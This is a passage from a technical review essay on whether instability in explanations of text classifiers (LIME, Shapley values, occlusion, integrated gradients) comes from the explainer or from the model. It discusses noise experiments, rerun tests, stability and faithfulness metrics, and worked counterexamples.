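The conclusion depends on how the researchers added the output noise. Adding a random number to each probability means that the probabilities no longer sum to 1, so they rescale them. If P is the original probability of the predicted label and e is the noise added to it, the new probability is

P̃ = (P + e) / (1 + Σeᵢ),

where the sum covers the noise added to every class.

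LIME, however, uses the class probabilities for many sampled texts with words deleted, so it matters whether each text gets its own noise or all of them share one draw. The paper doesn't specify which, and its formula has a noise term for each class but no index for the sampled text.

If all the texts share one draw, the ranking can't change. Take the earlier example in which a classifier gives "I love classical music" a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.60 without "love" and 0.90 without "classical". Suppose the noise is −0.20 for "positive" and +0.45 for "negative". The denominator is then 1.25, and every probability of "positive" falls by 0.20 before the division:

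| Text | Original probability | With shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| I love classical music | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| without "love" | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| without "classical" | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Deleting "love" originally lowered the probability by 0.35 and now lowers it by 0.28. Deleting "classical" lowered it by 0.05 and now lowers it by 0.04. Both scores have shrunk by a fifth, so "love" is still seven times as important as "classical", even though the classifier's confidence has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60.

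The same holds for all three explainers in the study. Shared noise multiplies each probability by one constant and adds another. In LIME's linear model, the intercept absorbs the added constant, and every word's coefficient is multiplied by the same factor. Shapley values use differences between outputs, so the added constant cancels and every score changes by the same factor. The ranking of the words by score size therefore stays the same, however fragile the explainer is.

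Separate noise for each text has a very different effect. If the noise for the text without "love" were +0.15 for "positive" and +0.10 for "negative", its new probability would be 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, the same as for the full sentence. The score for "love" would drop to zero, and "classical" would rank first.

The researchers more likely used the same noise draw for every sampled text than a separate draw for each. Tang calls the output noise "slight" in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Fragile Interpretations*, a 2022 master's thesis on the same experiment. But with a variance of 1, a typical draw changes a probability by about 1, the whole range a probability can have. With two classes, the denominator used for rescaling would be negative in about 24% of draws, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the classes. If each sampled text had its own noise of this size,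 a word's coefficient in a 20-word sentence would typically be off by about 0.14, assuming 200 sampled texts that each keep about half the words and ignoring the rescaling. Most words affect the probability by much less than that, so their order would be close to random, but the reported rankings didn't move.

If so, the experiment compared a disturbance that can change the ranking of the words with one that can't. Noise in the embeddings affects each sampled text differently, because each keeps a different set of words, so it can change some scores more than others. The gap between the two sets of results would then appear with any explainer of this kind, fragile or not, and wouldn't identify the source of the instability. Matching the accuracy at each level doesn't fix this, because two kinds of noise can reduce a classifier's accuracy equally but affect the sampled texts quite differently.

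A fairer version would measure how much the input noise changes the probability of each sampled text, then add independent random changes of the same size directly to the outputs. If the rankings changed about as much as they did under input noise, the explainers would be producing new rankings in response to any small irregularity in the outputs. If the rankings changed much less, the input noise would have to be changing the model's outputs more systematically, which would support Tang and colleagues.

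The analysis shows that a fall in probability doesn't change the ranking if the probabilities of the sampled texts all change in the same proportion. So when a rewording lowers the confidence and also changes the top word, the lower confidence alone isn't enough to explain the new top word.

### LIME's condition number

Tang and colleagues also support their conclusion by analyzing the calculation inside LIME. Finding the word scores amounts to solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each sampled text and one unknown for each word. The system's condition number limits how much a small error in the outputs can grow in the solution. They calculate it as the largest eigenvalue of the system's matrix divided by the smallest, and cite a rule of thumb that it should be below 30 for a stable system.

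One study simulated 500 sets of 200 sampled texts for a 20-word sentence. The condition number was between 5 and 6 in 392 simulations and between 6 and 7 in the other 108. For sentences of up to 40 words, it was mostly below 13. The study presents these results as evidence that LIME is relatively stable.

A condition number below 30 doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, though. With a condition number of 7, a 1% error in the outputs can change the scores by up to about 7% of their overall size, and a much smaller change can swap the ranks of two nearly tied words.

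The simulation also leaves out the longest texts in the study, the IMDB reviews, which average 268 words. The researchers say they used 200 sampled texts in the main experiment too. If each of 250 words has its own score, there are more unknowns than equations, so an ordinary linear fit has no single solution. LIME can still choose one by limiting the number of words it uses, but we can infer little about that case from the condition numbers for short sentences.

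Another limitation, for texts of any length, is that the condition number describes only the effect of changing the outputs while the sampled texts stay the same. LIME normally draws new sampled texts on every run.

### Running LIME again on the same input

Rerunning an explainer on an unchanged input is the clearest way to see how much instability the explainer adds, because the model and the input are both fixed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* reports running LIME 100 times on single inputs and recording the features it selected. With a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, the selected words could differ between runs, but the three words selected for a cryptography post never changed. The amount of variation therefore depends on the text, so a test on one post doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

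The paper also tested LIME on artificial data. Each example had eight numerical features. A decision tree divided the examples into six groups, and in each group three features determined the label. When LIME explained a random forest trained on these data, it often picked the features that divided the groups instead of the three that determined the label. For one group, LIME picked the right three when it sampled from a region a tenth as wide. The forest had evidently learned those features, but LIME missed them at its default setting. Changing a setting can therefore change the explanation even when the model and the input stay the same.

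*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs and introduced a way to reduce that variation. LIME often selects features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the linear model has not yet explained. If two features are nearly tied, a new random sample can reverse their order, and an early reversal can affect every later choice.

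S-LIME adds a statistical test at each step. It estimates whether the leading candidate would still lead if LIME drew a new sample. If the lead is too small to be sure, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)².

Here n is the current number of samples, Z_p measures the size of the lead relative to the sampling noise, and Z_α is the value Z_p must reach for the chosen confidence level. If the lead is half as large as it needs to be, S-LIME draws four times as many samples. If two features are exactly tied, no number of samples would be enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

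Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on the same input and computed the average Jaccard similarity between the features selected in different runs. One model was a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. The other was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs taken from hospital records (25 measurements for each of 24 hours).

| Input | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top five |
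|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first record | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second record | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For a single feature, the similarity is the share of pairs of runs that agree. Two runs of LIME therefore gave different top features 39% of the time for the same tumour, and 63% and 69% of the time for the sepsis records. LIME used 1,000 samples in these tests, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the sepsis records. Most of the variation disappeared with the larger samples, which confirms that it came from LIME's sampling.

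None of these inputs was text. A 20-word sentence gives LIME far fewer features to choose from than a hospital record with 600 inputs, but a long film review is closer to the hospital records. Agreement on the hospital records was poor even with 1,000 samples, five times as many as Tang and colleagues used for IMDB.

These results weaken any rewording study that uses LIME without reporting how much LIME's explanations vary on unchanged texts. Integrated gradients and occlusion involve no random sampling, so the results don't affect studies that use them. The low correlations that Sinha and colleagues found for integrated gradients must have a cause other than random sampling.

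### Comparing only inputs with similar scores

When a rewording lowers a model's confidence, researchers might blame the explainer for a change in the explanation that came from the model. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by comparing explanations only for inputs that the model scores similarly.

Their measure treats two inputs as similar if the model gives them the same label, they are numerically close, and their logits for that label differ by at most δ. It averages the distance between the explanation of the original input and the explanations of similar inputs. A lower value means a more stable explainer. The researchers used a separate network to generate similar inputs for each image they tested.

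Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate model and one poor one on each of three datasets, which contained handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. They then ranked explainers by their stability on each model. The two photograph models, for example, were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older measure, which compares nearby inputs that share a label, ranked the explainers differently for the accurate and poor models. For photographs, it placed integrated gradients last on the accurate model but fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the explainers the same way for both models. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that it measures the explainer and not how well the model was trained.

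A constant ranking could simply reflect the scale of each explainer's scores. The definition uses the distance between two sets of scores without dividing by the size of the scores. An explainer that produces small scores would therefore look stable on every model, just as differences in people's heights are smaller numbers in metres than in centimetres.

The scores in the experiments were also not always very similar. The example images use a δ of 5 logits, which the researchers say they set high to cover a wide set of inputs. In a two-class model, if the predicted label leads by 6 logits and its logit falls by 5 while the other stays the same, its probability drops from 0.998 to 0.73. The printed formula for training the generator also penalizes images whose logit has fallen by *less* than δ, which pushes the scores apart.

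Even if the scores matched exactly, the model could have reached them in different ways. In the function f(x) = 0.9 + 0.02 sin(100x), the points x = 0.0079 and x = 0.0236 both have a probability of 0.914, but the slope is about 1.4 at the first and −1.4 at the second. The new measure would penalize the gradient method for this difference, although the gradient is exactly right at both points. In text, a classifier could give two versions of a review the same score because of "clever" in one and "cinema" in the other, which is the change that worries Chen and Ji. Holding the score fixed rules out a change in confidence as the cause of the instability, but the instability could still come from the model.

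The study covers only images, where a generator can adjust each pixel slightly to keep the score nearly the same. Applying the idea to text would mean searching a list of rewordings for those that barely change the score.

### Stability that depends on the explainer

If instability came mainly from the model, different explainers should at least agree on which models are more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, report a case where explainers disagree on this ranking.

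One study trained three image classifiers, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. It compared each classifier's heat maps from two points in training, before and after the main part of the network was allowed to change. The comparison used 2,430 X-rays that all three classifiers had labelled correctly at both points. Two related gradient-based explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, produced the heat maps. The stability score is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either, so identical maps score 1.

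| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable model is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. A company could make InceptionV3 look better by reporting only the LayerCAM results. For X-rays showing COVID-19, InceptionV3 scored 0.720 under one explainer and 0.404 under the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability is meaningless without the name of the explainer, just as a claim of statistical significance has to include the name of the test.

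The result fits the example with x and y, where a ripple in the model mattered only under the plain gradient. But the model also affected stability, since ResNet50V2 was clearly the least stable under both explainers. A classifier can also score equally well under both explainers while they highlight different parts of the image, so DenseNet201's scores of 0.699 and 0.690 don't show that its explanations are right, or even that they agree.

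This evidence bears on rewording only indirectly. Like Kiourti and colleagues, Elangovan and Ting used images, and they measured changes across training rather than across inputs. The networks changed and became more accurate between the two points in training, so some change in the heat maps was to be expected.

Yang and colleagues' results are closer to the case of a reworded text. On film-review sentences, BERT looked much less stable than their BiLSTM under the plain gradient but about equally stable under LIME. A tester who had only the gradient results might have blamed BERT for the difference.

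### When explainers disagree about the same text

Using several explainers adds another difficulty because they often disagree even about an unchanged text. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed.

Most interviewees checked whether the explanations differed in their top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One described a denied loan application where one explainer treated a past bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another treated it as a reason against. Twenty-four of the 25 thought comparing the numerical scores directly was a mistake, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

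Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explainers, four datasets and eight models. The explainers often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

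A tester who adds a second explainer should therefore compare that explainer's ranking of the reworded text only with its ranking of the original. If one explainer is stable and the other isn't, the tester can't tell by majority vote or personal preference which one has described the model correctly.

### Tests that separate the sources

Running the explainer again is the most direct test of sampling noise. A tester could explain the original text 20 times and the reworded text 20 times, each time with a new random sample, then compare the top word in pairs of runs. Suppose it differs in 40% of pairs from the same text and 42% of pairs from different texts. The tester has then mostly measured LIME's noise, and the rewording has added almost nothing. If the figures are 5% and 60%, sampling can't be the main cause. The tester can check this by increasing the number of samples in each run, which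 should reduce sampling noise but not remove a real difference between the texts.

When explanations from integrated gradients or occlusion are unstable, a tester can look for the source by varying settings such as the baseline or the replacement for a deleted word, since rerunning the method with the same settings doesn't help identify it. If the instability appears with only one reasonable setting, it depends at least partly on the explainer.

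This test can be extended by changing the explainer. Instability that appears under several methods is more likely to come from the model, but only if the methods don't share the same weakness. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all measure the model's response to texts with missing words, which can be unnatural or ungrammatical. If all three are unstable, the cause may be the model's erratic behaviour on broken sentences, so it's better to include a gradient-based method too. Instability under only one method shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't prove that the method is wrong, because it could be the only one sensitive enough to detect a real change.

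Holding the output score fixed tests whether the explanation changes only when the model's confidence does. From a long list of permitted rewordings, the tester keeps those whose logits almost match the original's. Probabilities are too coarse for this when a model is very confident. In a two-class model, the gap between the two logits is 4.6 at a probability of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 in the study by Sinha and colleagues, but its logits could still have changed considerably.

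If the top word still changes when the score stays the same and reruns agree, either the model has relied on different words to reach that score or the explainer has misdescribed it. The tester can check by deleting the disputed words and scoring the review again. Suppose the explainer ranks "clever" first in the original review and "cinema" first in the reworded one. If deleting "cinema" lowers the score sharply in the reworded review but hardly at all in the original, the model's reliance on the word has changed. If deleting it makes little difference in either, the explainer is probably at fault, unless another word is enough to produce the same label when "cinema" is missing. Deleting the words in pairs would help rule that out.

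## Whether a faithful explanation must be stable

Anyone who blames an explainer for a changed explanation assumes that a faithful explanation would have stayed much the same. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued for a general version of this assumption, that an explainer should give similar explanations for similar inputs. Their measure, as Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) report it in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, is

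L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where E(x) is the explanation for input x and the maximum runs over every x′ in the dataset within a chosen distance of x. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a low value means a stable explainer. For the earlier function f(x) = 0.9 + 0.02 sin(100x), the gradient changes by about 4 between x = 0 and x = 0.031, which gives a ratio of about 129.

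The ratio k(x) that Ivankay and colleagues use has the same form, but it counts only texts that keep their label. The older measure has no such condition, so it also penalizes an explainer when its explanation changes because the prediction did.

Popular explainers do badly by this standard. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes experiments in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola slightly changed the inputs to nonlinear models. The outputs barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and Shapley values often changed drastically.

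Laugel and colleagues doubt that a high value means the explainer is at fault. They study counterfactual explanations, which explain a prediction by showing a nearby input that gets a different label. Two loan applicants with similar finances might get different explanations because the smallest change that would get one approved is a higher income, while for the other it is a smaller debt. Both explanations would be correct, and the high value would only reflect the shape of the model's decision boundary.

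They also point out that an explainer which gives the same explanation for every input, however wrong, gets a perfect score of zero. Few people would be fooled by an explainer that crude, but a subtler one could look up each word in a fixed list of emotional words without ever running the classifier. Its explanations would be stable under most synonym swaps and look very plausible while revealing nothing about the model.

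### Two words that are each enough

So a stable explanation can be unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, sometimes because the model is robust. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. Its output for "a superb, moving film" is 1 and stays at 1 when either word alone is deleted, so leave-one-out occlusion scores both words 0. Shapley values average over the orders in which the words can be added, and whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit, so each scores 0.5.

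Deleting "moving" leaves the output at 1, but the output then depends entirely on "superb", which gets a score of 1 under both methods. Replacing "moving" with "touching", a word this classifier ignores, has the same effect. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" gives the whole score to "moving". A tester who compared these two rewordings would see the same output but a different top word, which is the pattern that worries Chen and Ji.

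All of these scores are exact. They change because the classifier has a spare reason for its answer, and the spare reason is also what keeps the output constant. A classifier that gives half a point for each word behaves in the opposite way:

| Classifier | Output with both words | Output with "superb" only | Leave-one-out score for "superb" | Shapley value for "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 0.5, then 1 |
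| Half a point for each word | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 |

The half-point classifier gives "superb" the same score in both reviews, but removing one word halves its output. The more robust of the two classifiers therefore has the less stable explanation. Real reviews often contain several words of praise, so this kind of redundancy is probably common.

The example doesn't justify every unstable explanation, though. If the rule were "superb" or "cinema", the scores would change in the same way, but the classifier would have a serious fault.

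### Stability as a test of faithfulness

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, nevertheless use stability as a test of faithfulness, with a stricter definition of similar inputs. They replace a limited number of words with synonyms and require the model's output score, not just its label, to stay within a set threshold. Starting with the most important word, they choose the synonym that most changes the explanation's ranking of words, and continue until they reach the limit on replacements or on the change in score. They then measure stability as Spearman's correlation between the original and final rankings. They reason that if two texts are similar to the model, a faithful explanation should rank their words in a similar order. The "superb" or "moving" classifier is a counterexample even to this version, because its output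 doesn't change at all.

They also propose a test called sensitivity, which uses a single text. It adds noise to the embeddings of only those words that the explainer ranks highest, and looks for the smallest amount that changes the label:

ε = min ‖δ‖ such that f(e(x) + δ) ≠ f(e(x)).

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings of the whole text, and δ is the noise, which is zero for words the explainer did not pick. If the explainer has picked the words that matter, a little noise should be enough to change the label, so a lower ε suggests a more faithful explanation. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the embeddings in many small steps towards a different label.

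They compared these tests with two older ones that remove words. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls after deleting the top-ranked words, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. The experiments covered BERT and a BiLSTM, with 200 texts from each of three datasets. These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
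|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Gradient, by length | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |

Occlusion looked more faithful than the gradient's length under both removal tests and less faithful under the other two. The same reversal occurred on Yelp reviews. On AG News, the gradient's length looked more faithful under all four tests, so the ranking depends on the dataset as well as the test.

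The last two rows use the same gradients, but one takes the length of each word's gradient, ignoring its direction, and the other multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding. That choice alone changes the stability score from 0.850 to 0.336. This difference may help explain why Yang and colleagues found the plain gradient less stable than occlusion on BERT and SST-2, whereas Yin and colleagues found the gradient's length more stable.

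VaPGD, an explainer that Yin and colleagues introduced, did best on both sensitivity and stability for both models. It scores each word by how far PGD moves the word's embedding. Since the sensitivity test also uses PGD, VaPGD had an advantage there. Its stability result is more impressive, because that test swaps real words and doesn't use PGD. But an explainer that always ranked the words from left to right would get a perfect 1 for stability.

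Yin and colleagues advise people to choose an explainer based on the notion of faithfulness that fits their goal, and don't claim that any one test is decisive.

### Explanations that ought to change

The left-to-right explainer would fail a test that Manna and Sett (2024) propose in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They search for pairs of similar texts that receive different labels. The model's reasoning must differ between the two texts, they argue, so a faithful explanation should differ too. They call the size of this difference adversarial sensitivity and calculate it as

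d = (1 − τ) / 2,

where τ is a version of Kendall's tau that can compare rankings of different words. Like the numerator in Ivankay and colleagues' ratio, d runs from 0 to 1, but here a bigger change is better.

Manna and Sett find the pairs with three kinds of attack. One swaps words for similar ones, another changes characters, and the third changes details such as names, places and numbers. They keep a pair only if the model is at least 70% confident in the new label. The opposite test expects similar texts with similar outputs to have similar explanations. Manna and Sett consider that test too restrictive and vague, partly because the model's reasoning may have changed.

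Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because an explainer that ranked words at random would average a τ of about 0 and a d of about 0.5.

It's also doubtful that a faithful explanation must pass the test. A classifier might add up fixed weights for the ten words of a text and label it positive if the total is above zero. If the total is 0.5, replacing a word of weight 1 with a synonym of weight 0 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the label. The other nine words contribute the same as before. If we treat the synonym as the same item, only the 9 of 45 word pairs that include it can change order. Kendall's tau is therefore at least 0.6 and d is at most 0.2, so a perfectly faithful explanation would do worse on the test than a random one.

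The result also depends on the convention for which label the explainer scores. That calculation scores each word's contribution to "positive" in both texts. If the explainer instead scores contributions to the predicted label, every sign flips when the label does. The ranking is then almost reversed and d is at least 0.8, although the classifier does the same addition as before. Manna and Sett define a word's importance in relation to the predicted label, so some of the sensitivity they measure could come from this change of sign.

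Their test uses only pairs whose labels differ, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that keeps its label, but the principle behind it does. If an explanation should change when the model's reasoning changes, it should sometimes change even when the label stays the same. Deleting "moving" removes one of two sufficient reasons for a positive label, and an explanation that didn't reflect this would be incomplete.

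### Learning about one model or about the world

According to Hancox-Li, the importance of stability depends on what people want to explain. They can accept an unstable explanation if they only want to know how a particular model turned an input into an output, but they have more reason to demand stability if they want to learn about real patterns in the world, since similar things in the world usually have similar explanations. Data also contain small measurement errors, and conclusions about the world shouldn't depend on them.

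He uses "robust" in a broader sense than stability under rewording. He calls an explanation robust if several partly independent methods or models produce it. Scientists value this kind of agreement because errors are unlikely to coincide. If a method has three steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time, the method fails about 27% of the time. Three fully independent methods of that quality would all fail only about 2% of the time.

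That calculation is less reassuring for explainers such as LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. They all rely on texts with missing words, so they share weaknesses. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it's hard to say what counts as an independent method.

Hancox-Li's main example concerns the choice of model. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. He cites a study by Dong and Rudin of reoffending data, where models that gave less importance to criminal history gave more to race. An explanation could describe one of these models perfectly and still mislead a reader who concluded that race is unimportant. Organizations can also pick whichever model has the most acceptable explanation. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because experts can add sensible constraints to a model without losing accuracy.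 Hancox-Li replies that whether it is an advantage depends on whether the constraints reflect reality or the organization's convenience.

He also demands stable explanations outside science. An accurate description of one model isn't enough for a company that wants to improve its classifier, because the company needs to know which features will stay useful. Nor is it enough for a person refused credit, who will probably take an explanation as a justification.

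On this view, stability is separate from faithfulness to the model, but some uses of an explanation require it. In the "superb" or "moving" example, both sets of scores are right about the classifier, but a linguist studying how people praise films would still be puzzled that "superb" had no weight in one review and all of it in another. But stability under rewording is weak evidence of a real pattern. The toxicity classifier that flags every comment containing "Muslim" has very stable explanations, and they reflect a bias in the collected comments.

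*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, connects the two requirements more closely by arguing that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. In its example, a system translating from English to Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In a toy training set, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron in the network causes the masculine form. It might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would not. Both interpretations fit all of the training data, so no text like it can separate them. A text about a woman doctor or a male nurse could, and an interpretation that still fits such texts is more likely to be right.

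This is a good argument for testing interpretations on new inputs. The claim "this neuron detects men" has to hold across inputs, but the neuron's activity should vary from text to text, or it wouldn't be detecting anything. Likewise, "the classifier looks for 'superb' or 'moving'" is true of every review, even though the word scores change. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer explanations that keep predicting what the model does, rather than ones whose word scores stay similar. The paper has no measurements of its own on this point. It cites Yin and colleagues as evidence that robustness is an effective criterion, but their results also show how much the ranking of explainers depends on the test.

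### Masking tests that penalize robust models

If there were an accurate way to measure faithfulness, researchers could settle the dispute by checking whether the most faithful explanations are also the most stable. Many attempts at such a measure hide the words that an explainer ranks highest and record how the model responds. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, examine one called fidelity. It replaces words (strictly, tokens) with a marker for an unknown word, in order of importance, until the label changes:

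Fidelity = 1 − average of (C/N),

where N is the number of tokens in a text and C is the number hidden when the label changes. If the top few tokens are enough to change the label, fidelity is high. If the label never changes, the text gets the maximum penalty.

Crothers and colleagues give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", an excerpt from a positive film review. Integrated gradients correctly identified "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. Hiding all three lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but hiding more words raised it again. The label never changed, so the explanation got the worst possible score even though it had identified the right words.

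They calculated fidelity for BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, using integrated gradients each time. F1 measures how well a model classifies, with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.491 | 0.455 | 35% | 36% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.304 | 0.118 | 9% | 86% |
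| Civil Comments | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 88% | 94% |
| Climate tweets | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 6% | 14% |

The two models detect toxic Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but their fidelity scores differ greatly. RoBERTa's low score comes from the 86% of comments whose label never changed. If both results cover the same comments, an average of about 16% of the tokens in the remaining 14% had to be hidden before the label changed, compared with about 67% for BERT. So when the label did change, RoBERTa's explanations led to the decisive words much sooner.

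About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and hiding words in an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa is arguably right to keep its label, but doing so lowers its fidelity score. This is a serious problem when comparing robust and fragile models, because the measure can count a model's robustness as a failure of its explanation.

Hiding words also creates texts unlike anything in the training data. Crothers and colleagues found that hiding just two words in a short film review could move the models' internal representation of it far from those of ordinary texts. A model's response to such a text may be poor evidence of how it handles real reviews. Adversarial training also had inconsistent effects on fidelity. For BERT on unaltered texts from Civil Comments, fidelity rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on the attack used in training.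 On SST-2 it stayed between 0.454 and 0.499, close to the original 0.491.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can't fairly compare the interpretability of different models, but they still accept the tests for comparing explanations of the same model.

### Tests that resemble the explainers they rank

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* rejects even that narrower use. Comprehensiveness for a single word is the same calculation as leave-one-out occlusion, so a test of this kind measures how closely one attribution method agrees with another. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* shows the effect with a BERT classifier on SST-2 and three explainers. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with alternatives that a language model considers likely. HEDGE keeps the word and blanks out the others. The paper scored all three under different versions of a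 common test called the area over the perturbation curve, where higher is better:

| Explainer | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each explainer scores best on the version of the test that most resembles its own procedure. Anyone introducing a new explainer could therefore make it look the most faithful by choosing a suitable test. Occlusion's good scores for comprehensiveness in the experiments by Yin and colleagues may also be partly due to this resemblance.

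Human judgement can't serve as the standard either. In the same paper, researchers trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they removed the questions but kept the passages and answer options, the model gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A person would need the question, but a faithful explanation of this model might give it little weight.

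Stability tests that require only a constant label have a related weakness, because with two labels, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. Yin and colleagues' limit on the output score is stricter, but the "superb" or "moving" classifier meets it exactly even though the reason for its output changes.

### Three criteria, three winners

The disagreement between tests could mean that some are simply bad measurements of the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue instead that they measure different things. They compare three criteria. In the formulas, s(x) is the model's score for the label it predicts on x, φ is the list of word scores, and R is the set of words that an explanation names as important:

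- Infidelity(φ) = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²
- Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(only the words in R)
- Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(all words except those in R)

Infidelity measures how poorly the word scores φ predict the drop in the model's output over a range of changes I to the input. The predicted drop is φ·I, which for deletions is the sum of the deleted words' scores. Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness.

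Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, which we can treat as words A, B, C and D. With all four present, the score is 20. Deleting A lowers it by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. When only two words remain, the score is 1 for AB, 7 for BC, 6 for CD and 5 for AD.

Three explanations of the full text can be scored on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. For the first two metrics, R consists of the two highest-scoring words. Infidelity is an average over the four single deletions.

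| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

In the second row, keeping only B and C gives a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Deleting them leaves A and D with a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. The single deletions actually lower the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the explanation's errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and the average of their squares is 102/4 = 25.5.

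Each criterion picks a different explanation as the most faithful. The model behaves normally, since adding a word never lowers its score in this example. A matters most when the other three words are present, but A and B alone barely raise the score. The proof shows only that such conflicts can occur, not how often. Yin and colleagues found conflicting rankings on SST-2 and Yelp, which suggests that tests of faithfulness also conflict outside constructed examples.

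According to Shanklin and colleagues, the conflict arises because word scores can be read as different claims. A high score for "superb" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, that the word is enough to support the prediction, or that the output would fall by a certain amount without it. People have to decide which claim they need before anyone can test whether it is true. Shanklin and colleagues work through this choice for the notices that US lenders send to applicants they reject.

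The same distinction helps answer whether a faithful explanation must be stable. When infidelity is averaged over single deletions, the only perfect scores for "superb" and "moving" in "a superb, moving film" are both 0. After "moving" is deleted, the only perfect score for "superb" is 1. An explainer that is perfectly faithful in this sense must therefore be unstable.

If the average also includes the deletion of both words together, with equal weight, the leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, because they predict no fall when the output drops by 1. The Shapley values of 0.5 have a lower infidelity of (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, with a score of one third for each word. Even then, the score for "superb" would still have to rise to 1 after "moving" is deleted.

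Under sufficiency, however, an explanation that names only "superb" gets a perfect score of 0 for both reviews, because the word alone always produces an output of 1. That explanation is faithful and completely stable, even though the output depends on "superb" only in the shorter review.

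## Training models whose predictions and explanations are both stable

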